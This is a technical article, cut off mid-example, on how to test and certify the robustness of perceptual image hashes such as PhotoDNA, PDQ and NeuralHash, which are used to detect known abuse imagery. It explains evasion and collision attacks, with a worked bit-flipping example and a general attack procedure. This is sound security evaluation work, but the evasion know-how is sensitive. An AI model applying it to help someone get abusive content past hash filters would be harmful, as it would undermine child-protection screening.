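# Testing and certifying perceptual hashes: what attack success rates and worst-case guarantees each show

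## What a perceptual hash does and the two ways to judge its robustness

A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image so that images that look alike get similar codes. Online platforms compare these codes to recognise copies of known images, even if the copies have been resized, compressed or cropped. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes hash matching as a possible primary means of detecting known illegal or harmful images. How well hash matching works depends on how far someone can alter a copy before the system stops recognising it. Researchers measure this either by counting how often a fixed set of alterations prevents recognition or by proving that no alteration of a stated size can prevent it.

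### From image to match decision

A hash function takes a file and returns a short identifier, the hash. The same file always yields the same hash. Cryptographic hash functions, such as SHA, are used to check whether two files are identical. They have an "avalanche effect", which means that changing one pixel of an image produces a completely different hash. A cryptographic hash can't match a re-saved or resized copy to the original, because the data have changed even if the picture looks the same.

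A perceptual hash function is meant to turn small changes to an image into small changes to its hash, so that the distance between two hashes approximates the similarity a person would see. Ofcom knows of no function that avoids both kinds of error, which are giving similar hashes to dissimilar images and giving dissimilar hashes to similar ones. The comparison is between whole pictures, not their subjects. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. Perceptual hashing finds copies of known images, so a platform needs other tools to find new ones.

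Matching takes four steps.

1. The platform hashes the reference, which is the registered image, and stores the result. It need not keep the image itself.
2. When a user submits an image, the query, the platform hashes it with the same function.
3. The platform measures the distance between the two hashes. For hashes made of bits, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which the two codes differ.
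4. The platform compares that distance with the match threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a match.

A reference r and a query q match when D(f(r), f(q)) ≤ T, where f is the hash function, D is the distance and T is the threshold. Some systems measure similarity instead of distance and require it to be at or above the threshold. A looser threshold catches more heavily altered copies but also matches more unrelated images, so the right setting depends on which error is worse for the application.

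### A worked example with eight bits

Average hashing is one of the simplest perceptual hashes. A toy version shrinks the image to eight grey squares, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and calculates their average brightness. It then writes 1 for every square brighter than the average and 0 for every other square. In this example, the match threshold is two bits.

| Image | Brightness of the eight squares | Average | Hash | Distance from reference | Decision |
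|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 200, 180, 105, 40, 190, 100, 125, 20 | 120 | 11001010 | – | – |
| Compressed copy | 198, 181, 108, 42, 189, 101, 117, 24 | 120 | 11001000 | 1 | match |
| Deliberately altered copy | 200, 180, 125, 40, 190, 125, 110, 20 | 123.75 | 11101100 | 3 | non-match |
| Unrelated image | 30, 60, 210, 150, 45, 170, 190, 85 | 117.5 | 00110110 | 6 | non-match |

Compression lowered the seventh square from 125 to 117, just below the average, which flipped one bit. The copy still matches. In the deliberately altered copy, someone changed the three squares with values nearest the average so that each value crossed it. This flipped three bits, so the copy no longer matches, even though the other five squares are unchanged.

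Eight bits are far too few for real use. Of the 256 possible codes, 37 lie within two bits of any given code, so if codes were evenly spread, about one in seven unrelated images would match by chance.

### Three deployed hashes and what they are for

Three hashes appear throughout the research. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft began developing with Dartmouth College in 2009, converts an image to greyscale, lays a grid over it and produces 144 numbers. PDQ, which Meta released as open source in 2019, breaks an image into waves of light and dark and produces 256 bits. NeuralHash, which Apple presented in 2021, passes an image through a neural network and produces 96 bits.

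Thresholds cannot be compared across these hashes. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of hashes with provable robustness, adds up the differences between two hashes position by position and counts them as a match if the total is at most 1,800 for PhotoDNA, 90 for PDQ or 20 for NeuralHash. These are the researchers' settings, and platforms may use others. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) says NeuralHash gives a slightly cropped, resized or black-and-white copy exactly the same hash as its original. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) notes that Microsoft has not disclosed its threshold for PhotoDNA.

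The best-known use of perceptual hashes is finding known illegal images, above all child sexual abuse material. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and hundreds of technology companies use PhotoDNA for this purpose. Similar hash databases exist for terrorist content and for intimate images shared without consent. Apple designed NeuralHash to check photos on users' devices before they were uploaded to iCloud, but dropped the plan in December 2022 (MacRumors, *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos*, 2022). Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that NeuralHash was still present on Apple devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed.

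Copyright monitoring is an older use of perceptual hashes, and YouTube's Content ID is an early example. A newer use is provenance, or establishing where an image came from. *DINOHash* (Singhi, Gupta and Struppek, 2025) presents an open-source hash for recognising AI-generated images. Unlike a watermark, which embeds a signal in the image, a hash leaves the image unchanged.

### Evasion, collision and the size of a change

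Evasion means changing a copy of a registered image so that it no longer matches. If the system would have missed the copy even without the change, that is a failure of the hash, not a result of the attack. The attack success rate is therefore the share of correctly matched copies that stop matching after a tested change.

A collision is the reverse error, a match between two images that do not look alike. Some collisions are accidental, and others are forced by an attacker who alters one image until its hash falls within the threshold of another's. Yang and colleagues describe several motives for forcing a collision: to get a harmless image blocked, to flood a platform with false alarms, or to make an illegal image match an entry on a list of permitted ones. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, however, use "collision" only for identical hashes and call a pair within the threshold a near-collision.

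Raising the match threshold makes evasion harder but collisions easier. If the threshold in the eight-bit example were eight, no one could evade a match, because two eight-bit codes can differ in at most eight places, but every image would also match every other. A low evasion rate therefore means little unless the collision rate is reported with it.

To compare attacks, researchers measure the size of the perturbation, which is the change added to an image's pixel values. Two norms measure this size. The L-infinity norm is the largest pixel change, and the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. In the deliberately altered copy above, the changes were +20, +25 and −15, so the L-infinity norm is 25 and the L2 norm is √(400 + 625 + 225), or about 35.4. If all eight squares had changed by 25, the L-infinity norm would still be 25, but the L2 norm would have doubled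 to about 70.7.

Both norms also depend on the scale of the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, common in machine learning, the same alteration has an L-infinity norm of about 0.10 and an L2 norm of about 0.14. Neither norm describes rotation or cropping well, because these edits move picture content to new positions, which can change the pixel values a great deal even when a viewer notices little.

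Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the hash, including the distance measure, the threshold and any added defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the outputs, and must either submit images or build the attack on a different hash and hope it also works on the target.

Which assumption is realistic depends on the hash. PDQ's code is public. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone. They had leaked code that computes PhotoDNA hashes but no public account of the mathematics, so they treated it as a black box. Ofcom says operators face a dilemma because secrecy makes attacks harder, but public scrutiny could lead to better functions with fewer accidental errors.

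### Two statements about robustness

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines the two kinds of robustness. Empirical robustness means that none of the changes someone tested broke the match. Certified robustness means there is a proof that no change in a given set can break the match, including changes nobody has tested.

The eight-bit hash shows how both can be true of one image. Suppose a tester sets an attack budget, the largest perturbation a test may use, of 15 brightness levels per square and tries three changes to the reference: brightening every square by 15, darkening every square by 15, and the compression from the table. Uniform brightening and darkening shift the average by the same amount as the squares, so they flip no bits. Compression flips one bit. The attack success rate is zero out of three, and the empirical statement is correct.

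However, a change that the tester did not try evades detection within the same budget. Raising the third square by 8 and the sixth by 13, while lowering the other six by 13, changes the hash to 11101100, which is three bits from the reference.

If each square can change by at most 11 levels, it can move by at most 19.25 levels relative to the average. Its own change contributes up to seven-eighths of 11, and changes to the other seven squares contribute up to the same amount. Only the third and seventh squares of the reference are that close to the average, so at most two bits can flip. The match therefore survives every perturbation with an L-infinity norm of up to 11, however an attacker constructs it.

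The proof stops at 11 levels, but no perturbation of up to 12 levels can break the match, though this simple argument is too coarse to show it. A certificate gives a lower limit on robustness, so an image without one may still resist attack.

Researchers prove robustness for real hashes either by calculating guaranteed limits on a neural network's output or by taking a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. They report the results as a certified no-evasion rate or a certified radius. The certified no-evasion rate is the share of test images proved safe from evasion at a given perturbation size. The certified radius is the perturbation size below which the match decision for an image provably stays the same.

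Tests and certificates also differ in the changes they can cover. A test can include any change the tester can run, such as rotation, heavy cropping or a large perturbation, but it covers only those on its list, the attack suite. A certificate covers all of the infinitely many changes in a stated set, and none outside it. Sun and colleagues certify against perturbations to the query up to a given L2 norm, with the reference held fixed, and use tests for colour changes, rotation and other ordinary edits.

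Most of the figures for comparing tests with certificates come from two studies. One is CertPHash, which Yang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They train a neural network to reproduce the hashes of an existing function, with provable limits on how far a perturbation can move the network's output. Their certificates apply to the new network, not to PDQ or PhotoDNA, which platforms run.

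In August 2026, Sun and colleagues published DualShield, a defence that leaves the hash function unchanged. It slightly alters each reference image before the image is published and decides each match by a vote over noisy copies. They added it to eight existing hashes, including NeuralHash and two CertPHash networks, but not to PDQ or PhotoDNA itself.

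## Stating the claim: attacker, permitted changes and match threshold

An attack success rate or a certificate holds only under the conditions of the test or proof behind it. Before running anything, an evaluator should write down the attacker's goal, knowledge and query limit, which image the attacker may alter and by how much, and the match threshold. The CertPHash and DualShield studies differ on most of these points.

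| Condition | Yang and colleagues (CertPHash) | Sun and colleagues (DualShield) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Evasion and forced collision | Evasion, with accidental collisions counted as a check |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box | White-box and black-box |
| Limit on effort | 100 attack steps | 1,500 queries in the black-box attack |
| Perturbations in the proofs | L-infinity up to 8/255, or L2 up to 0.2 | L2 up to about 0.3 |
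| Perturbations in the evasion attacks | L2 of about 3.7 on photographs | L2 up to 40, 90 or 180 |
| Image size | 64×64 photographs, 28×28 digits | 512×512 photographs and generated images |
| Match threshold | 90 for PDQ, 1,800 for PhotoDNA, 20 for NeuralHash | 20% of bits for every hash |

### The attacker

Even the white-box attacker in the DualShield tests can't predict the vote's random noise, which the platform draws afresh for each comparison. The black-box attacker can't see the network's gradients, which show how small pixel changes would change the hash, but gets the Hamming score from each query. A platform that reveals only whether it blocked an upload gives an attacker less information.

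The claim should state the query limit. If a black-box attack never succeeds in this test, it has failed within 1,500 queries, and an attacker who makes more queries may succeed. A claim that depends on the attacker not having the code no longer holds if the code leaks.

In an evasion test, the attacker normally controls only the submitted image, not the stored reference, the hash function or the threshold. For DualShield, Sun and colleagues also assume that the attacker can obtain only the "hardened" reference, the version altered before publication. This is plausible when a photographer first publishes a picture through the platform, but much less plausible for known illegal images, which were in circulation before any platform could harden them. For those images, the results for voting over noisy copies without hardening are the better guide.

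### The permitted changes

A certificate needs an exact set of changes, such as every perturbation with an L-infinity norm of up to 8/255. A test leaves more room for choice. Yang and colleagues trained networks to resist L-infinity perturbations, then deliberately attacked them with L2 perturbations. They set the attack budget by raising the L2 norm until attacks almost always evaded an undefended network, then used that norm as the maximum for the defended networks. The budget therefore reflects how easily the undefended network broke, rather than what a viewer would notice. Sun and colleagues used the same three budgets for all eight hashes.

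The studies also classify ordinary edits differently. Yang and colleagues treat rotation, cropping and compression as tests of the hash's functionality and report them separately from attacks. Sun and colleagues report how often the hash misses copies edited in these ways as a "transformation" attack success rate. Failure to match a rotated image would therefore count against functionality in the first study and against robustness in the second.

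One test applied DualShield to NeuralHash with a match threshold of 20% of bits. A white-box attacker started from the hardened image and could change only the query, by an L2 norm of up to 40 at 512×512 pixels. The attacker evaded none of 300 matches within that limit, but evaded 60% of them when the limit was raised to 180.

### The match threshold

Meta's documentation for its perceptual hash PDQ recommends treating two hashes as a match if they differ by 31 bits or fewer, as quoted on the page for a third-party version of PDQ (pkg.go.dev, *pdq*, 2026). Dalins, Wilson and Boudry's *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of Meta's hashing algorithms, reports that PDQ's developers considered a distance of 30 or less a good measure for confident matches. Two randomly selected hashes would differ by 128 bits on average.

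| Threshold for a 256-bit hash | Largest distance that matches | Share of bits |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ's documentation | 31 | 12% |
| DualShield's 20% rule | 51 | 20% |
| CertPHash's setting for PDQ | 90 | 35% |

If an attack moves a copy's hash 60 bits away from the reference, it succeeds at a threshold of 31 or 51 but fails at 90. Yang and colleagues took 90 from earlier research, which makes their results easier to compare with that research. But a low evasion rate in their PDQ tests doesn't show that the rate would also be low on a platform that follows the documentation.

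The looser threshold produces more false matches between unrelated images. If each bit of two unrelated hashes had an independent, even chance of matching, about one unrelated pair in a million would differ by 90 bits or fewer. A platform that compared every upload with a million stored hashes would then expect roughly one false match per upload. At a threshold of 51 bits, the chance for each pair would be about 2 in 10²³. Real hashes are less evenly spread than this assumes, so these figures are only a rough guide.

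The same percentage threshold isn't equally strict for every hash. Under the same coin-toss assumption, a 20% threshold would match about one unrelated pair in a billion for NeuralHash's 96 bits, far more often than for 256 bits. A percentage of bits doesn't directly apply to PhotoDNA, because its hash consists of numbers rather than bits. A fairer comparison would set each hash's threshold to produce the same rate of accidental matches, and then compare evasion.

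Yang and colleagues tested how the threshold affects provable collision resistance, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a network trained to reproduce PDQ hashes. They measured the certified no-collision rate, the collision counterpart of the certified no-evasion rate. Raising only the threshold, from 1 to 20 to 90, lowered this rate slightly, from 98.25% to 95.72% to 95.41%.

PDQ gives each image a quality score from 0 to 100, and nearly featureless images score close to zero because their hashes are unreliable. PDQ's documentation, as quoted on pkg.go.dev, also recommends discarding hashes that score 49 or less. If an evaluator keeps such images in the test set, the results will include errors that a platform following this advice would not make, so the claim should state whether low-scoring hashes were discarded.

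### Why evasion figures need collision figures

C-PDQ, the CertPHash network trained to imitate PDQ, is one of the eight hashes in the DualShield study. It behaves much like the eight-bit hash with a threshold of eight, which nobody could evade because it matched everything. With DualShield added, no white-box or black-box attack evaded C-PDQ at any of the three budgets, and neither did any ordinary edit at the lowest tested strength. Its certified radius equalled the highest in the study.

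Sun and colleagues also ran each hash on 2,000 pairs of unrelated images, drawn from 100 photographs. C-PDQ wrongly matched every pair, with and without DualShield, although it would rank first or joint first on every measure if judged on the evasion figures alone.

Natural photographs were all within C-PDQ's match threshold of one another, but an attack algorithm could still construct an image outside it. Before DualShield was added, white-box attacks evaded C-PDQ for 84.7% of pairs at the smallest budget and 100% at the largest. DualShield stopped those attacks without making the hash any better at telling images apart.

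Sun and colleagues attribute the collisions to the configuration of the underlying hash, and note that DualShield isn't meant to repair it. The training data may be part of the cause. The PDQ-based network for which Yang and colleagues report certificates was trained on handwritten digits, while the DualShield tests used photographs and generated pictures.

Including C-PDQ also flatters the averages. Over all eight hashes, DualShield's average white-box attack success rate is 11.8%. Without C-PDQ it is 13.5%.

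The collision test needs enough pairs to detect the error rates that matter. With DualShield, five of the eight hashes produced no collisions in 2,000 pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, that result would only rule out collision rates above about 1 in 670, at 95% confidence. The pairs reuse the same 100 photographs, so they provide less evidence than 2,000 independent pairs would. A service with a million stored hashes would need a far larger test to estimate how many false matches to expect.

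### Converting L2 norms to grey levels

An L2 norm adds up changes over the whole image, so its size means little until someone converts it to a change per value. A 512×512 colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, which makes 786,432 values. The square root of that number is about 887. On a scale from 0 to 1, one grey level (one step on the usual 0–255 scale) is 1/255. The conversion is

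average change in grey levels = 255 × L2 norm / √n,

where n is the number of values and the average is the root mean square, which gives larger changes more weight. Changing every value by exactly one level gives an L2 norm of 887/255, or about 3.5.

A large change in a small area can also have the same L2 norm. The last column below gives the largest black square that an attacker could turn white within each norm.

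| L2 norm at 512×512 | Average change per value | Largest black square turned white |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 levels | None |
| 3.5 | 1 level | 2×2 pixels |
| 40 | 11.5 levels | 23×23 pixels |
| 90 | 26 levels | 51×51 pixels |
| 180 | 52 levels | 103×103 pixels |

An L2 norm of 0.3, about the size of DualShield's certified radii, is very small. In a file that stores whole grey levels, an attacker limited to this norm can change at most 5,852 of the 786,432 values, by one level each. Rounding a resized picture to whole grey levels typically produces a larger L2 change, about 1.0.

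The attack budgets are large by comparison, but the defence may also make large changes. DualShield's hardening may alter each value by up to 16 levels, so the L2 norm of its change can reach about 56, which is more than the smallest attack budget.

Sun and colleagues state the attack budgets for pixel values from 0 to 1 but label the certified radii "normalized-input coordinates", which can also mean values rescaled for a particular network. Their method adds the noise to images with pixel values from 0 to 1, so the table uses that scale for both. A test report should state the scale next to every norm.

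### Why image size matters

Yang and colleagues certify photographs after shrinking them to 64×64 pixels. An image of that size has 12,288 colour values, and the square root of that number is about 111, one-eighth of the figure for a 512×512 image. The same L2 norm therefore means a root-mean-square change per value eight times as large.

| Image | Number of values | L2 norm of one grey level everywhere | Average change at an L2 norm of 0.2 |
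|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28, greyscale | 784 | 0.11 | 1.8 levels |
| 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 0.43 | 0.46 levels |
| 512×512, colour | 786,432 | 3.5 | 0.06 levels |

Attack budgets with very different L2 norms can allow changes of similar size per value. An L2 norm of 3.7 at 64×64 averages about 8.5 grey levels per value, while DualShield's smallest budget of 40 at 512×512 averages 11.5. An L-infinity norm doesn't need to be adjusted for image size.

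Multiplying the radius for a 64×64 image by eight gives a norm for a 512×512 image with the same average change per pixel. The attacker alters the larger image before the system shrinks it, so whether the scaled radius is a valid certificate for that image depends on the shrinking method.

Suppose the system shrinks a 512×512 image to 64×64 by replacing each 8×8 block with its average. This divides the L2 norm of any perturbation by at least eight, so a certified radius of 0.2 at 64×64 would guarantee a radius of 1.6 at 512×512, ignoring rounding. If the system instead keeps one pixel from each block, an attacker could put the whole perturbation into those pixels. Its norm would not shrink, and the guaranteed radius would remain 0.2.

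According to pkg.go.dev, PDQ shrinks an image to at most 512×512 pixels, converts it to greyscale, and then smooths and reduces it to 64×64. A perturbation measured on the uploaded file is a different quantity from one measured on PDQ's internal 64×64 image, so an evaluator who claims robustness has to state at which stage they measured the perturbation.

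## Testing against ordinary image changes

People resize, crop, compress and recolour pictures with no intent to evade a filter, and a perceptual hash has to recognise the altered copies. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, distinguishes resistance to normal processing from security against someone who targets the algorithm. A test of ordinary edits measures only the first, so a hash that passes it may still fail against a deliberate attack.

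### Running the test

1. Fix the match threshold before looking at any results. If the platform has no threshold of its own, set one on a separate collection of unregistered images.
2. Choose the transformations, and several strengths of each.
3. Check that an unaltered copy of each reference matches, then apply every transformation to it.
4. Pair each reference with altered copies of other images. Altering the unrelated images matters because some edits, such as heavy blur, remove the detail that tells pictures apart.
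5. Count the missed matches (altered copies that fall outside the threshold) and the false matches (unrelated pairs that fall within it). Report both for each transformation and strength, with the number of pairs.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, October 2026) is a benchmark that evaluators can consult for current practice. It compares 21 ways of matching images, including PDQ and DINOHash, on a registry of 98,985 product photographs. It leaves out PhotoDNA and NeuralHash for licensing reasons. The researchers set each threshold on half of their unregistered images and checked it on the other half. With a target of 1% false matches among unregistered queries, the rates on the second half ranged from 0.2% to 1.3%.

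The four studies with results on ordinary edits tested different edits and counted different outcomes. COCO, in the second row, is a public collection of photographs of people and everyday objects.

| Study | Changes tested | Test images | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinebach | JPEG compression, resizing and small crops | 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses | Share matched at thresholds from 0 to 300 |
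| Yang and colleagues | 16 kinds, including flips, rotation, colour changes and erased patches | COCO photographs at 64×64 pixels | ROC-AUC |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 kinds: brightness, contrast, cropping, blur, noise, JPEG compression and rotation | 150 images from three collections | Missed matches at a threshold of 20% of bits |
| Kazempourradi and colleagues | 35 changes, including screenshots, overlays and two chains of edits | 2,000 registered product photographs | Share detected at a threshold set on unrelated images |

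### A rate at one threshold and ROC-AUC

A missed-match rate describes the hash at a single threshold, while ROC-AUC summarises all thresholds in one number. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of altered copies that match against the share of unrelated pairs that match, as the threshold moves from strict to loose. This area equals the chance that a random altered copy is closer to its reference than the two images in a random unrelated pair are to each other. A hash that separates the two groups perfectly scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

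A hash can have a perfect ROC-AUC and still miss altered copies at the threshold a platform uses. Suppose four altered copies are 10, 20, 45 and 60 bits from their references, and every unrelated pair is at least 100 bits apart. The ROC-AUC is 1, but at the threshold of 31 in PDQ's documentation, the hash misses two of the four copies. At a threshold of 90, it misses none.

Yang and colleagues convert distances into scores with a formula that contains the match threshold. Changing the threshold changes the scores but not their order, so the ROC-AUC stays the same. Their ROC-AUC figures therefore can't show whether 90 is a good threshold for PDQ or 1,800 for PhotoDNA.

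ROC-AUC also says little about very low false-match rates, which matter most when a platform compares each upload with a large database. Two hashes can both score 0.98 and behave quite differently:

- With the first, 2% of altered copies are farther from their references than any unrelated pair. A well-chosen threshold catches the other 98% with no false matches.
- With the second, 2% of unrelated pairs are closer together than any altered copy is to its reference. Any threshold that catches even one copy also matches those 2%, which means about 20,000 false matches for one query against a million references.

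The October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues shows how large the gap can be. It reports how often the true original is the closest item in the registry, which needs no threshold, and how often it is also within a threshold set to allow one false match in ten million comparisons. PDQ falls from 57.9% on the first measure to 49.5% on the second. OpenCLIP, a general-purpose image network, falls from 86.4% to 35.6%. A 64-bit average hash, the full-size counterpart of the eight-bit example, falls from 50.3% to zero.

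### CertPHash on COCO photographs

In the test by Yang and colleagues, CertPHash had the highest average ROC-AUC over the 16 transformations.

| Hash | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| CertPHash | 0.98 |
| PhotoDNA | 0.93 |
| PDQ | 0.92 |
| NeuralHash | 0.84 |

PDQ did worst on geometric changes such as rotation and cropping. PhotoDNA was sensitive to resizing and to changes in brightness and contrast, and NeuralHash did poorly on strong versions of many transformations. CertPHash scored above 0.95 for rotations of up to 32 degrees. For crops, it scored above 0.99 when more than 48 of the 64 pixels on each side remained, and 0.84 when only 32 remained.

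These figures are good evidence that a hash trained for certified robustness can still work for ordinary use, but weaker evidence that CertPHash would beat PDQ on a platform. CertPHash was trained on randomly rotated, cropped, flipped, recoloured and compressed images, so its training covered many of the changes in the test. Yang and colleagues give this as one reason for its lead. A comparison network with similar training but no certified bounds did about as well, and slightly better on strong perspective changes.

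The October benchmark found a similar advantage for methods tested on the kind of data they were trained on. Some of its methods had been trained on DISC21, a copy-detection collection whose training images and test queries were made with the same editing software. On DISC21, the best of these methods scored 0.917 for average precision, a measure that also covers all thresholds, while DINOv2-S, a general-purpose network, scored 0.444. The gap was smaller on product photographs, where they scored 0.815 and 0.703.

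The CertPHash average also comes from a network trained against perturbations of up to 1/255, the smallest setting in the study. In a separate comparison of training settings, raising this limit to 8/255 had little effect on the share of altered copies recognised but slightly increased false matches.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a predefined set of transformations can't represent the unlimited variation of the real world, but they use one because studies need a common list to compare results. Some transformations on such a list may be unfair tests of any hash. Setting brightness to zero, for example, turns every picture black and leaves nothing to match.

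### What an average can hide

SSCD, a neural network trained to detect copies, is one of the eight hashes to which Sun and colleagues added the DualShield defence. With DualShield, SSCD missed an average of 23.6% of altered copies. The miss rate was close to that average for blur but far from it for every other transformation.

| Change, at its mildest tested strength | SSCD alone | With voting only | With full DualShield |
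|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 2.0% | 35.0% | 79.3% |
| Rotation | 1.3% | 31.7% | 69.0% |
| Blur | 0% | 0.8% | 17.2% |
| Brightness | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Contrast | 0% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Noise | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Average | 0.5% | 13.4% | 23.6% |

A platform would miss almost no copies if people there mostly recompress images, but it would miss most copies if they often trim the edges. The mildest crop on the list keeps 90% of each side and the mildest rotation is 2 degrees, so someone might make these edits just to straighten a photograph.

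The columns also show the effect of each part of the defence separately. Voting over noisy copies made SSCD worse on every kind of edit. Hardening the reference removed the new errors for brightness and contrast but more than doubled those for cropping and rotation. The middle column applies to images already in circulation.

The average depends on which image changes the evaluator includes. Without cropping and rotation, it would be 3.4%. Adding seven changes that cause no misses would halve the full list's average to 11.8%, although the hash would be no better. Averaging over hashes hides even more of the variation. DualShield's missed-match rate across all eight hashes is 6.0%.

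The number of pairs behind each percentage also matters. Sun and colleagues used 150 images, but no whole number out of 150 gives 69.0% or 17.2%. The three non-zero rates fit 23, 20 and 5 misses out of 29 pairs, or the same proportions of a multiple of 29, such as 145. The most likely explanation is that the rates leave out pairs that failed to match before the edit. Users would experience those failures, so a test report should also give their number.

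### Strengths and combinations outside the test

Sun and colleagues report SSCD figures only for the mildest setting of each image change, though they also list crops that keep 80% and 70% of each side, rotations of 5 and 10 degrees, and JPEG qualities down to 40. A rate of zero at JPEG quality 95, which barely alters a picture, is weak evidence about the rate at quality 40.

Performance can also collapse between two neighbouring settings. Steinebach shrank photographs to 400 pixels on the longer side, altered them and compared their PhotoDNA hashes with those of the originals. At a threshold of 75, these shares still matched:

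| Change | Share matched |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 80 | 75.8% |
| The same, after removing one row and one column of pixels | 65.7% |
| The same, after removing four rows and four columns | 3.2% |
| The same, after removing nine rows and nine columns | 0% |

A test suite that removed only one row would have missed the problem. Raising the threshold helps, but tolerating the loss of nine rows and columns required a threshold between 225 and 250, which also causes more unrelated images to match. Steinebach's thresholds appear to be Euclidean distances, so they aren't comparable with the 1,800 that Yang and colleagues use for summed differences.

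A test may miss whole kinds of change. CertPHash's 16 transformations and DualShield's seven both leave out screenshots and pasting the picture onto another one. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested both changes, and none of the classical hashes, including PDQ, found the original when it appeared inside a screenshot or at half size on another photograph. The best method of any kind found the original for 18% of the screenshots. PDQ handled compression, rescaling and colour changes almost perfectly, but it never ranked the original first after a crop that kept 70% of each side or a rotation of 15 degrees.

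Some gaps that testing finds are easy to close. When the researchers checked all eight mirrored and quarter-turned versions of each query, PDQ's detection rate rose from 49.5% to 54.6%.

Combinations of image changes are harder to cover in tests. A blur that flips 18 bits of an image's PDQ hash and a crop that flips 20 would each still produce a match at a threshold of 31 bits. If they flip different bits, a copy with both changes would differ by 38 bits and would not match. Testing blur and cropping separately would not reveal this failure.

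DualShield's seven transformations have 24 settings in total. Chaining two different transformations gives 492 combinations, counting each order separately, and chaining three gives 8,376. No evaluator will test all of these on every image, so evaluators usually include a few chains that resemble real use. The October benchmark has two. One imitates a social media upload by shrinking, compressing and cropping the image. The other imitates photographing a picture again by changing the perspective, adding blur and sensor noise, changing the tones and compressing the result.

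Training a hash on more combinations of edits can also increase false matches. When Yang and colleagues raised the maximum number of random edits per training image from two to five, the false-match rate rose from zero to between 4% and 10%, depending on the transformation.

### How much a run without failures proves

Even for a change that is on the list, a test uses only a sample of images. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, gives the highest true failure rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. For k failures in n independent pairs, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. With no failures, this simplifies to

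upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n for large samples.

| Result | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 failures in 29 pairs | 9.8% |
| 0 failures in 150 pairs | 2.0% |
| 1 failure in 150 pairs | 3.1% |
| 0 failures in 2,000 pairs | 0.15% |
| 0 failures in 3 million pairs | 0.0001% |

If a hash missed 2% of copies, about one in 20 tests with 150 pairs would still show no misses. The zeros for SSCD with DualShield may be weaker evidence. If they come from only 29 pairs, the true miss rate for each of those changes could be almost 10%. The failure on cropping is clear even with 29 pairs, because 23 misses give a lower bound of 63% on the true miss rate at the same confidence level.

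A bound of 2% may be acceptable for missed matches. False matches need much larger tests, because each query is compared with every reference in the database. For the five DualShield hashes that had no collisions in 2,000 pairs, the bound is 0.15%. At that rate, one query against a million references could give 1,500 false matches. The true number may be far lower, but 2,000 pairs are too few to establish that.

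Kazempourradi and colleagues apply the same method, with a two-sided interval, to false detections of watermarks. They calculate that 3,688 independent images without a false detection are needed to bring the upper limit on the false detection rate below 0.1%. For image matching, they note that keeping false matches to 1% of queries in a registry of ten million would require a false match rate of about one in a billion per comparison, which is lower than their benchmark can measure.

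A claimed error rate is suspect if it is too low to confirm by counting errors in a test. Steinebach cites a claim from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate is below one in a trillion. Confirming that by counting alone would take about three trillion independent comparisons without a false positive. Steinebach suspects that the figure mixes test results with mathematical assumptions.

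The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but DualShield's 2,000 collision pairs reuse the same 100 photographs. Using each photograph only once would leave 50 pairs, and finding no collisions in 50 pairs would still allow a collision rate of up to 5.8%. The upper bound supported by the 2,000 pairs is therefore somewhere between 0.15% and 5.8%.

In the October benchmark's video test, the researchers set thresholds on 500 queries, aiming for false matches on 1% of unregistered queries. On new clips, the false-match rate was between 3.2% and 6.8%. The 500 queries were 25 versions each of only 20 clips, and versions of the same clip tend to pass or fail together, which can make a threshold unreliable. The researchers therefore treat each source item, rather than each altered copy, as the unit when they calculate uncertainty.

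Even with enough independent images, the bound covers only new images of the same kind, with the same change at the same strength and the same threshold. A 2% bound for crops that keep 90% of each side doesn't apply to crops that keep 80%, or to another collection of images. Kazempourradi and colleagues first removed near-identical product pictures, such as the same artwork on different phone cases, from their set of unrelated images. When they left those pictures in, they needed a much stricter threshold to keep false matches at 1% of queries, and PDQ's detection rate fell from 49.5% to 21.4%.

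## Testing against deliberate attacks

A deliberate attack uses information from the hash to search for a change that breaks the match, whereas an edit such as a 10% crop is the same for every hash. The attack's success rate depends on both how well it searches and how well the hash resists, so an evaluator who reports a low rate has to show that the attack was strong.

### How an attack becomes a measurement

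Most attacks follow the same procedure.

1. Choose an objective, which is a number that shows how close an altered copy is to evading the match.
2. Set the attack budget.
3. Change the copy slightly in a direction that improves the objective, and repeat. If the total change exceeds the budget, shrink it back to the limit.
4. Restart from several random points within the budget, because a search can get stuck.
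5. Count a success if any restart produces a copy that no longer matches.

In the eight-bit hash, counting flipped bits is a poor objective for the attack because most small changes don't push a square across the average, so the count stays the same and gives no guidance. With a match threshold of two bits, the attacker has to flip three. The squares nearest the average of 120 are the seventh (5 levels above), the third (15 below) and the sixth (20 below). A better objective is the total distance these three squares still have to move to reach the average, which starts at 40. Raising the third and sixth squares and lowering the other six reduces this total. Suppose each step changes every square by one level.

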